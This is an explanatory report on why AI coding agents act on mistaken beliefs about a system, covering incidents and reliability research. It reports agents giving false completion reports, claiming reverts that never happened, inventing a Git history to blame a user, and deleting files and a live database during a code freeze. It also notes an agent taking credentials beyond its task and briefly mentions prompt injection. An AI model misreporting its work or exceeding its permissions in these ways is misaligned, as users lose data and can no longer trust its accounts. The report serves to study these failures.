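# AI agents that act on mistaken results: reliability, false completion reports and accountability

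## From a request to actions and a report

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it act through tools and read the results. Early coding assistants mostly suggested lines of code, which a programmer accepted or rejected. Agents edit files, run commands, query databases and rent machines from cloud providers, often with nobody watching. Each step relies on the agent's interpretation of what earlier steps did. If that interpretation is wrong, the agent may destroy data or run up costs, and may still tell its user that the task went well.

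*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a case in which a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up infrastructure on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent set up an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and created needless duplicates of other services. It never checked how much data there was, what the price tiers cost or what the developer's account already contained, and it gave no warning about any of this. Six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400 for an environment that should have cost roughly $30. The case is known from the developer's own complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub, and such complaints rarely include a full trace of the run. The reported amounts are consistent, since six months of database charges at $375 comes to $2,250, nearly all of the bill.

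The agent's beliefs, its actions and its report to the developer are best considered separately. "Belief" here means whatever the agent's choices take for granted, and implies nothing about the inner life of language models. This agent acted as though a small trial dataset needed an enterprise database, and as though the account were empty. It may have had no view about the price at all. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the failure to a lack of cost awareness and a silent default to expensive settings, so the agent's mistake was probably that it never considered the price. Whatever it believed, it had created a database that cost money every month. Every sentence in its report may have been true, since the developer had asked for infrastructure and got it, but the report was misleading because of what it left out.

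An agent can also make a real edit but misreport its effect, or report an action it never took. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose server kept failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added code to create the tables at start-up and wrote that this ensured they would exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent rechecked its work and found that the new code discarded every block of database instructions because each block began with a comment. In another complaint that Al Hasan and Biswas quote, a developer had told an agent to add new code to a live service and leave the existing code alone. The agent altered a configuration file anyway, and when the developer objected, it claimed to have reverted the file, although the alteration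 was still there.

Checking one of the three therefore reveals little about the others. The Azure database, for example, would have passed any test of whether it stored data and answered queries.

### The agent loop

The way an agent works explains why its beliefs, actions and reports can easily diverge. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the working cycle of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude Code describes essentially the same one.

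A run begins with a request in plain language. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, adds standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the arguments each one takes, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and a few facts about the machine. The request and these additions form the context, which is the text available to the model when it chooses its next step. In Bolin's example, the only facts about the machine are the current directory and the name of the program that accepts typed commands, so the model starts with very little information about the system it is about to change.

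The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to run a command, edit a file or use a service. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project. The model's first tool call names a tool (`shell`), a command (`cat README.md`, which prints the file) and the directory to run it in. The harness, not the model, runs the command if its permissions allow, and adds the output to the context under the same identifier as the call. It then sends the full context back to the model, which produces another message or tool call. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls on a single request.

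The loop stops when the model writes a message with no tool call, which the harness treats as the sign that the work is over. Every turn of the conversation ends with such a message, but Bolin points out that the agent's main product is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine.

Anthropic's documentation describes a short run in which a user asks the model to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. A test is a small program that checks whether other code behaves as it should. On the first pass, the model asks for the tests to run, and three fail. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three succeed. On the fourth, it only writes a sentence telling the user that the bug is fixed and the tests succeed.

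That sentence is true, and the output from the third pass is in the context to support it. But the loop does not require such support. If the model had skipped the second test run and written the same sentence straight after the edit, the harness would still have delivered it. Anthropic's user guide *Loop engineering* says that the loop ends when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and that the user gets back something the agent "believes works". The harness also gives each finished run a status, which can be "success". This status means that the run ended on its own rather than crashing or hitting a limit on turns or spending. The harness assigns it without comparing the state of the system with the request.

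During a run, all of the model's information about the system comes from returned text. A disk listing, for example, describes the disk at the moment the command ran. If a colleague deletes a file a minute later, the context won't reflect the deletion until a later tool call reveals it. Refusals also arrive as text. According to Anthropic, when the harness blocks a tool call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

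The text can also get shorter, because every model has a maximum context length. When a long run approaches that limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Detail is also lost when an agent hands part of its task to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. The first agent receives only the subagent's final response, so it knows about as much about the delegated work as a user knows about the first agent's work.

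In the Azure case, the price could have entered the context only if the agent had looked it up, and it did not. The developer received the bill long after the run ended. Claude Code offers a spending cap, but the cap counts only the cost of the model's own responses, so it would not include the cost of a rented database.

A run of four passes is easy to follow, but many runs are now far longer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for its research tasks. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The rates differed widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them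 to users. OpenAI estimated both the length of the tasks and the agents' success, so the figures are a rough guide, but they show how much work agents now do between human checks.

Few people will follow an agent's work for hours. Developers who hand over a task come back to a report, as Yang and colleagues observe, and use it to decide what to review and accept. Agents that pick up the work in a new session also depend on records of earlier work. The closing message, which began as the signal that ends a loop, has become the main account of the work for the developer or agent who takes it up next.

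### What agents handle: exit codes, commits, credentials

Some technical objects recur in cases where an agent's beliefs are wrong. One is the exit code, a number that a command returns when it finishes. By convention, zero means that the program detected no error, and any other number means that something went wrong. The exit code is useful but limited, because a routine that discards every instruction it should carry out, like the one in the missing-tables case, can still return zero.

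Programmers keep the history of their code in a version-control system, nearly always Git. A commit is a saved snapshot of the project's files in that history, and a diff lists the lines on which two versions differ. With commits and diffs, a person can see what an agent changed and go back to an earlier state. They cover only the project's files, so returning to an old commit does not restore deleted database rows or cancel a rented server. A diff also helps only if the person can read it directly. The agent that claimed to have reverted the configuration file told the developer that the diff showed no changes, when in fact it did.

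That agent was working on production, the live system that users depend on. Careful teams first try changes on staging, a separate copy. Staging is deliberately made to resemble production, even in its table names, and a single address or setting may be the only difference. An agent can therefore be right about staging but run the command on production. In the configuration-file case, the agent had also added a software library without checking that the hosting platform could run it. The live service crashed, and the developer had to do an emergency rollback to the previous working version.

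A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of the right to use it. The service can't check what the credential is being used for. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that was asked to find out why part of a program was returning an authorization error. It searched the developer's machine, took secrets from a settings file and used them in a request of its own. What an agent can do depends on the credentials it can reach, and those may allow far more than its user meant to grant.

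A backup is a copy of data kept separate from the original, so that if one is lost, the other survives. It protects less if the same credential can delete both, because one mistaken command may then destroy them together.

Lastly, many teams now define their servers and databases in code instead of setting them up by clicking through a provider's website. They describe what should exist in text files, and a tool such as Terraform compares that description with its record of what exists, then creates, changes or deletes resources until the two match. Agents can do this easily because they work in text, but small edits can have very large effects. Changing one word may change a database's size and cost, and removing a few lines can make the tool delete the database they describe.

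### Mistake, attack and deception

None of the cases so far needed an attacker. Al Hasan and Biswas study unintended harm that arises in benign, goal-directed use, which they distinguish from security research on whether an outsider can push a model into doing damage. In one kind of attack, known as prompt injection, a stranger plants instructions in a web page or a file. The model may follow them because whatever a tool returns goes into the same context as the user's request. Two incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas mention illustrate the difference between attacks and unintended harm. Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer, was attacked and narrowly avoided distributing unsafe code through a compromised release of its extension. The agent of Replit, a company that hosts software projects, was doing its ordinary work when it deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which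 nobody is supposed to change anything.

Deliberate deception is harder to establish. The model must have had the truth available and made a false statement in order to mislead, and the text of a report seldom shows whether it did. Al Hasan and Biswas use "deception" for claims to have done something without evidence of having done it, and "fabrication" for cases where the agent also forges the evidence, such as a test log. They add that both words describe patterns in the output, not the model's intent. Yang and colleagues prefer the term "unfaithful reporting", which likewise covers false or unsupported claims whatever their cause.

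Agents sometimes confess to a false report, but a confession is weak evidence of a motive. One agent broke a working component, invented a Git history to explain the crash, and later wrote, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." The confession came from the same kind of loop as the false history, in which a model writes whatever its context makes likely. It needs checking as much as any other report.

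Usually the agent makes an honest mistake. It acts on a false premise that nobody planted, then reports what it believes happened. Some misleading reports do not fit this description, because the agent's own transcript contradicts them. In either case, the user can start by checking the result. If the agent says it has restored a file, the user can look at the file without first knowing the agent's motive.

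## Where an agent's false premises come from

An agent acts on a false premise when it relies on an untrue assumption about its task or the system. The mistake can come long before the damage. An agent that deletes the wrong folder in its fortieth tool call may have misread a disk listing in its twelfth and handled everything in between correctly. Investigators can look for the misreading in the transcript, which stores the messages, tool calls and tool outputs from one run in order.

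The incidents that users have described in detail suggest six common sources, each with its own sign in the transcript.

| Source of the false premise | Sign in the transcript |
|---|---|
| A failed command read as a success | An error message or non-zero exit code, then a step that needs the command to have worked |
| An ambiguous or empty output filled in by a guess | Output that is blank, cut short or open to several explanations, then a definite statement about the system |
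| Old information treated as current | A decision based on a file or listing from much earlier, with no fresh look in between |
| One object mistaken for another | A command aimed at a name or path whose real target the agent never looked up |
| Another agent's claim accepted unchecked | A statement whose only support is a message from another agent |
| Details lost when a long context is summarised | An action that contradicts an instruction or fact from before the summary |

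One incident can involve several of these categories, but it is useful to separate them because they call for different remedies. For example, a harness can stop a run when a command returns an error, but that check would not stop an agent that guessed without receiving an error.

### Failed commands and unclear outputs

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands. The AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells the case from Gupta's post-mortem, and a Hacker News discussion, copied on the site frontpage, quotes some of the commands. Gupta asked the agent to rename its working folder and move the files there into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder while running inside it, and proposed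 creating the new folder and then moving the files.

The agent first ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, with the path `..\anuraag_xyz project`. The two dots stand for the folder one level up, so the new folder should have appeared on Gupta's desktop, beside the old one. It then ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, in which the asterisk stands for every file in the current folder. Some subfolders stayed behind, and the agent tried to move those separately. Gupta could not find the new folder on his desktop. When he asked the agent to undo the moves, it found nothing to bring back. The agent concluded that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", that it had wrongly believed the moves succeeded, and that the files were lost.

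Every move relied on a folder that apparently never existed. Gupta faults the agent for skipping a read-after-write check, which means inspecting the system after an action to confirm that the action took effect. Here the check would have been a single command to list the desktop's contents.

A missing folder is dangerous on Windows because the `move` command can also rename files. According to tldr's *move*, a short reference guide, the command puts a file into the target if the target is an existing folder, and otherwise renames the file. So `move notes.txt ..\archive` puts the file into the folder "archive" if there is one. If there isn't, Windows moves the file up one level, names it "archive" and reports no error. A backslash at the end of the path removes the ambiguity. When a participant in the Hacker News discussion tried this with a missing folder, Windows reported that it could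 not find the path and moved nothing.

Gupta's explanation of the loss relies on the renaming rule, under which each file in turn took the name "anuraag_xyz project" and overwrote the one before, until only the last was left. Press coverage repeated this, but readers on Hacker News found several problems with it. Gupta had written that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and that an AI had helped with the analysis. One reader pointed out that the overwriting should have left a single file with the folder's name on the desktop, and that the agent's later output showed no such file. Another reported that `move` with an asterisk and a missing target stops with an error instead of overwriting anything. A third said that Windows creates the missing folder in that case, which contradicts both Gupta and the second reader.

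Microsoft's documentation also fits the explanation poorly. According to its page on `move`, the command prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file, unless it runs from a batch script (a file of stored commands) or someone has turned the prompt off. The outcome also depends on which program interpreted the commands. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to what it calls a purported record of the PowerShell conversation, and in PowerShell, a separate Windows command language, `move` is another name for `Move-Item`. When several files are moved to a missing folder with `Move-Item` in Microsoft's example, the first file takes the folder's name, an error appears and the other files stay where they were. The chain of overwriting would therefore need special conditions. One reader suggested that the agent's harness may have created them by running its commands as a batch script.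 Another wondered whether `mkdir` failed because the harness kept the agent inside its project folder and the path with two dots would have led outside it.

The cause of the loss therefore remains unsettled, even with the agent's confession. The phrase "likely failed silently" suggests that the model had no error message and was guessing about the failure, as it had earlier guessed about the success. If so, this is a case of unclear output rather than an ignored error. Many commands print nothing when they succeed, so a model that sees a blank result has some reason to carry on, but the result can also be blank because the harness failed to pass along an error. One developer in the discussion had seen agents that couldn't determine whether a command had failed, and others that received output too short to be useful.

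An empty result from a database query is similarly ambiguous. It may mean that the table is empty, that the query contains a mistake, or that the agent has connected to the wrong database. In the Replit case, the agent deleted a database during a code freeze while working for Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr. The database held 1,206 records of executives and data on nearly 1,200 companies. Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* reproduces an account from the news site Ars Technica in which the agent attributed its unauthorised commands to "panicking in response to empty queries". This is another confession, so it is weak evidence of a cause, but it is consistent with an agent that mistook missing rows for a fault and tried to repair it. The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the database, but he tried the rollback function anyway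 and it worked. If he had accepted this second false premise, he might have given up recoverable data.

Clear output can still be misleading. *CLI*, a bug report on the forum of the note-taking program Obsidian, describes a command that moves a note into a folder that was just created. The command prints "Moved:" and returns exit code zero, but the note then disappears from the program's file list and search until the user reloads the program. An agent that read this output carefully would still believe that the user could find the note. To discover the problem, it would have to search for the note as the user would.

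### Information that has gone out of date or out of reach

A tool's output may be accurate when it arrives and wrong when the agent uses it. One developer on Hacker News reported that Claude tried to hard-reset a Git repository, which throws away every change since the last commit, without checking whether all those changes were its own. The agent's knowledge of the project dated from its own edits, and it acted as if nobody else had changed anything since. That assumption is often safe on a laptop with one user, but in a shared folder, or with a second agent at work, it can erase hours of a colleague's work.

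An outdated premise is easy to overlook in a transcript, because each step seems to have evidence behind it. The agent read the file, and the file did contain what the agent believed. The reader has to check whether anything changed between the time the agent read the file and the time it acted. This agent's transcript may not record that change.

A fresh reading does not help if the model ignores what it implies. Another developer had Claude work through a to-do list, and Claude started on an item that was already ticked off. It found files in the folder for that work, deleted them and wrote new ones. When the developer asked why, it replied that it had thought the task was still open and had removed the files because they were already there. The files were evidence that somebody had done the task, but the agent treated them as an obstacle.

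The missing fact may also have been in the agent's context earlier and dropped out. A user of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, watched it garble a file during an edit. Copilot then announced that it would delete the file and recreate it from memory, but its context no longer held enough of the original. It was acting on the false premise that it still had the text, and it had no direct way to notice the error. An instruction can also drop out when the harness summarises a long conversation. The model's input is then the same as if nobody had given the instruction, so only a person or program with the older messages can spot the gap, by comparing them with the summary.

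These are users' recollections, and none has a full record. They show that such mistakes happen but not how often.

### One object mistaken for another

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post is no longer available. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reported that there was no independent confirmation of how many files were lost. Several outlets covered the case, but they relied on the post or on one another, so their agreement adds little evidence.

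InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that a developer used an agent to repair software for analysing past data on stock options. The developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of the eleven repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the "mirror".

The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement that would first delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. These led to the developer's working files.

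A script that deletes a folder and everything in it typically deletes each file, then does the same inside each subfolder. When it reaches a junction, it should remove the link and leave the destination alone. According to the developer's analysis, the agent's script instead left the junctions in place, followed them and deleted the files at their destinations. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions. Of those, 7,332 were files in the old mirror, and the developer took the remaining 48,218 to be files in the live project.

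The script also reached the `.git` folder, where Git keeps a project's history on the local machine. InternetUA reports that Git's index survived but the stored contents did not, so Git could still list thousands of file names but not restore the files. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. The agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

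The agent seems to have been trying to follow its instructions. Deleting an old test copy is a reasonable way to rebuild it, and an order to leave the originals alone can't stop an agent that believes it is deleting only the copy. Its report was also honest, but it wrongly assumed that everything inside the test copy was part of the copy. Windows can show whether a folder is a junction, but SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says the agent treated the junctions as real folders.

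This kind of mistake is hard to see in a transcript because the commands look right. "Mirror" is a sensible name for something disposable, and a reviewer who read only the script's target would probably have approved it. The misleading part was in the folder's contents.

Names can mislead in simpler ways. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory, which holds all of the user's own files, for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a "variable collision". A variable is a name for a value in a script, such as a folder's path. If two parts of the script use the same name, one value can replace the other, and a correctly written delete command then points at the wrong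 folder.

### Why models guess instead of stopping

In most of these incidents the agent could have checked before it acted, or stopped and asked. It did neither partly because of how the loop works. A tool call needs arguments, such as a path or a database name, and a language model fills them in with whatever text is likely given its context. In nearly all the examples a model could have learned from, the likely next step after a `mkdir` command with no visible error is to use the new folder. Asking a question ends the run with the task undone, and there may be nobody available to answer.

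Scoring can strengthen the habit of guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 test questions, and its guesses on the other 50 would be right one time in five. If the test counts only correct answers, a guess can't lower the score, and the model scores 50 if it declines to guess and 60 if it guesses. A model trained or selected by such a measure will tend to guess, and so will an agent if the measure is the number of tasks that appear finished.

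A different scoring rule reverses the incentive to guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gives its factual test, AA-Omniscience, 15% of the weight in its overall index of model ability: 10% for accuracy and 5% for not "hallucinating", which here means giving a wrong answer when the model could have declined. If the two parts are added together, the model in the example earns 10 of the 15 points by declining, 5 for accuracy and 5 for never answering wrongly. By guessing, it earns 6 for accuracy and none for avoiding wrong answers, so its total is 4 points lower even though accuracy has twice the weight.

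A model can score high for accuracy and still guess often when it does not know the answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That ranking reflects how much the model knows, not how often it guesses.

The test also covers facts about the world, not the state of a computer system. A model can't work out from general knowledge whether a certain folder exists on a certain laptop. An agent can find out with one command, so its reliability here depends on whether it checks. How readily a model guesses at quiz questions may not predict how carefully it checks a file system, so results on a factual test are a poor basis for choosing which agent to trust with a database.

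### Claims passed between agents

Many systems now divide a job among several agents, so an agent can also get a false premise from another agent's report. If a subagent reports that all the tests passed, the main agent receives that claim instead of the test output, and may repeat it to the user without having seen any evidence for it. The main agent's transcript will then contain a definite statement with no tool output to support it. The subagent's transcript may contain the evidence, or may show that there was none.

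Teams of agents also leave checks undone because each member keeps to its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same work. In the main team experiments, a manager split the job into eight pieces, and eight coders each wrote one piece in a shared folder. All members of a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiments with five Anthropic models.

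One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers measured the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

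Teams chose worse than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will do.

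To find out why, the researchers had another model, Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the program and noticed harm less often, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they did notice. Some agents passed the problem to a colleague or explained it away. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present.

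A statistical analysis of the sepsis runs supports this explanation. Across the models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. When the analysis controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This result is only a correlation. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its findings even though it had to support each one with a quotation. The link was weaker on the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

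The researchers tried requiring reviewers to approve each piece, having coders review one another, and having the manager review the work. They then repeated all three with reviewers told to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these consistently brought teams back to the level of a single agent. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two strongest models, but did not reliably help elsewhere.

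The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work and to name one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the team's score by about 32 points, compared with 26 for the safety lead alone and 15 for the written requirements alone. The two measures seem to work differently. Naming a lead made agents test the whole program and act on what they found. With written requirements, agents tested the program and noticed problems about as rarely as before, and the researchers infer that the document made each coder more cautious within its own piece. Even with both measures, the team remained 8 points below the single agent on the news task with Opus 4.6.

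The study measured how teams of agents weighed safety against cost. It did not count false statements passed between agents, and it covered only Anthropic's models. It is relevant to false premises because a coding agent that finishes one piece and moves on acts as if someone else had tested the whole system. In these teams, often no one had, even when a reviewer had approved the separate pieces. Anyone who runs a team of agents can make one agent responsible for running the finished system and allow it to fix the problems it finds.

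## Estimating the risk of a long task

An agent has more chances to go wrong in a long task than in a short one. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability p, and one error ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Under these assumptions, an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right would complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

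If the agent or its harness catches and repairs 80% of the errors, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error. The chance of completing 50 steps then rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%, and the chance of completing 500 rises to 37%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to a chosen level s. Solving pⁿ = s gives n = ln s / ln p. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of success falls to 90% after about 10 steps and to 50% after about 69. At 99.5%, it falls to 50% after about 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can manage, even though the improvement would barely show in a short test.

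### Where the formula goes wrong

Sinha and colleagues offer these assumptions as simplifications, and real agents break all of them. First, errors cluster, because some tasks are hard for an agent however often it tries. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) reports that USEagent, a software-engineering agent, solved 33.2% of its test tasks in one try. If tries were independent, five fresh tries at each task would have solved 86.7% of them, but they solved only 49.5%. For OpenHands, another coding agent, the prediction was 79.0% and the result was 44.1%.

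Errors within a task probably cluster too. An agent that mistakes a live folder for a copy will make an error at every later step that uses the folder, while an agent without that false premise may make none. For a given average error rate, clustering produces more flawless runs and more runs with many errors than the formula predicts.

It also ignores errors that agents repair or that never mattered. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents browsing websites, editing documents and working across several applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked the labels. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors without help. Half of the repairs took no more than two or three steps, but one took 78. Agents repaired 55% of errors on browser and desktop tasks, and 33% on a separate set of web tasks. Lowering the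 repair rate from 80% to 55% reduces the chance of completing the 50-step task above from about 90% to about 80%.

Agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they repaired every error, 20.6% of those in which they repaired none, and 18.0% of those in which they repaired only some. One remaining error may be enough to make a task fail, although some runs succeeded despite unrepaired errors. These figures are correlations, though, and easy tasks may produce both more repairs and more successes.

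Newer models may repair more of their errors. On tasks where all the desktop agents made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%. Duan and colleagues also built a program that predicts from the last few steps whether an agent will repair a given error. Depending on the agent, the program identified 59% to 75% of the errors that stayed unrepaired, and about seven in ten of its warnings were correct. However, someone has to notice the error before the program can make a prediction.

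Most of these errors, such as typing in the wrong box, were also easy to undo. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a database can't repair the error however quickly it notices, so a repair rate from tasks like these should not be used to estimate the risk of destructive commands.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy can also fall during a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving language models a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The context listed common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if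 it got about one turn in twenty wrong, which is far above the error rate on the first turn.

The growing length of the context could have caused the decline, so the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the new number properly, even if the total it started from was wrong. After an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start because the context was longer, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still got worse as that share rose.

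Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a language model to continue its context in a likely way, and a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. "Thinking" models, which are further trained to reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many agents now run on such models, so self-conditioning may matter less in practice than these results suggest.

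The three later experiments described here tested related ideas, but none repeated the running-total test on models from 2026. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent succeeded in 40.1% of the runs with no invalid actions, but in only 6.7% of those where failed actions and their error messages filled at least 40% of the context. Hard tasks could explain much of that gap, since they cause both invalid actions and failed runs.

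To isolate the effect of the history, Wang and colleagues paused runs a quarter or half of the way through, then continued each one from the same state, with the same number of actions left but extra text in the context. Adding one failed action with its error message lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, while neutral text of the same length lowered it by 0.9 to 2.3. With three failed actions, the drop was 8.2 to 8.8 points, against 5.6 to 5.9 for neutral text. Across all the comparisons, the failures therefore lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did, but with three failed actions, most of the loss came from the added length.

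*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports the opposite of the running-total result for a simpler task, in which the model only had to increase a counter in fixed steps. The study used one family of non-thinking models and 20 runs in most conditions. Its uncertainty intervals were so wide that some error rates it describes as stable could have doubled. Whether past errors cause new ones seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

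Removing an error from an agent's history can reduce the accuracy of its next steps if the error remains in the work itself. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. The grid was left as it was, and either GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 took over. When the history was rewritten so that the first agent seemed to have entered the right value, the share of correct next entries fell from 50% to 44%. In a separate test, the new model got 66% of the next entries right with a note that identified the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% with an uninformative note of the same length.

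The wrong entry was usually one that the researchers scored, and a model that relied on the rewritten history had no cue to correct it. A second test, on database changes, gave a similar result. When a change had not taken effect, models completed 45% of tasks if the history contained an accurate failure message and 28% if it contained a false success message. Neither test measured self-conditioning directly, because nearly all the models were continuing another model's work.

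In the running-total task, non-thinking models did better when the researchers removed old turns from the context. Those turns had changed nothing outside the conversation, but an agent's errors often leave damaged files or wrong database entries. Before restarting an agent with a clean context, its user should also restore the system or tell the agent exactly what is still wrong in the system.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

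Test results for agents often give pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that all k tries succeed is pᵏ. For an agent with a 90% success rate, at least one of eight tries is almost certain to succeed, but all eight succeed only 43% of the time.

Both calculations treat the tries as independent. If the agent instead always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its average is still 90%, but both measures are now 90% too. An agent that averages 90% may therefore have anywhere from a 43% to a 90% chance of succeeding on all eight tries, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Finding where an agent falls in that range requires running the same tasks repeatedly.

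Pass@k suits tasks where someone can recognise a good result and safely discard the others, such as searching for a faster version of a function. An agent that updates a customer database every night has to succeed every time, because the data may already have changed by the time anyone can discard a failed attempt.

Retries in the same context raise a further problem because the context still contains the failed tries. Verdent, which makes a coding agent, reported that its agent solved 76.1% of a set of real programming problems in one try and 81.2% within three. If every try had an independent 76.1% chance of success, three tries would have solved 98.6%. Yang attributes the shortfall to the earlier failures in the context and calculates that a retry succeeds only 11.3% of the time. But Yang derived that figure from the 81.2% result, so the fact that it reproduces the result is not evidence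 for the explanation. USEagent and OpenHands fell short by about twice as much with fresh contexts, so hard problems alone could explain Verdent's result.

Several recent proposals try to measure reliability more directly. Khanal, Tao and Zhou's *Beyond pass@1* (2026) proposes a set of measures for long tasks and, by Yang's account, found in 23,392 runs that performance fell more than proportionally as tasks got longer. Sinha and colleagues' formula for task length works with any required success rate. In one test that required 80%, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. Duan and colleagues record which errors an agent repairs and how long the repairs take. Pakhomov and colleagues restore a system to a state that already contains an error and measure how well an agent continues from there. Their method comes closest to testing what happens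 after a false premise.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

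The 27 hours measure how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. The agent fails half of the tasks of that length, which is far too many for work that nobody checks. The compounding formula gives a rough idea of the lengths at which an agent would be more reliable. If the chance of failure is the same for each hour of human work, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has a 90% horizon of about 4 hours and a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. The 90% and 99% figures are illustrations, not METR's measurements, and the true figures would be lower if the model fails some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length.

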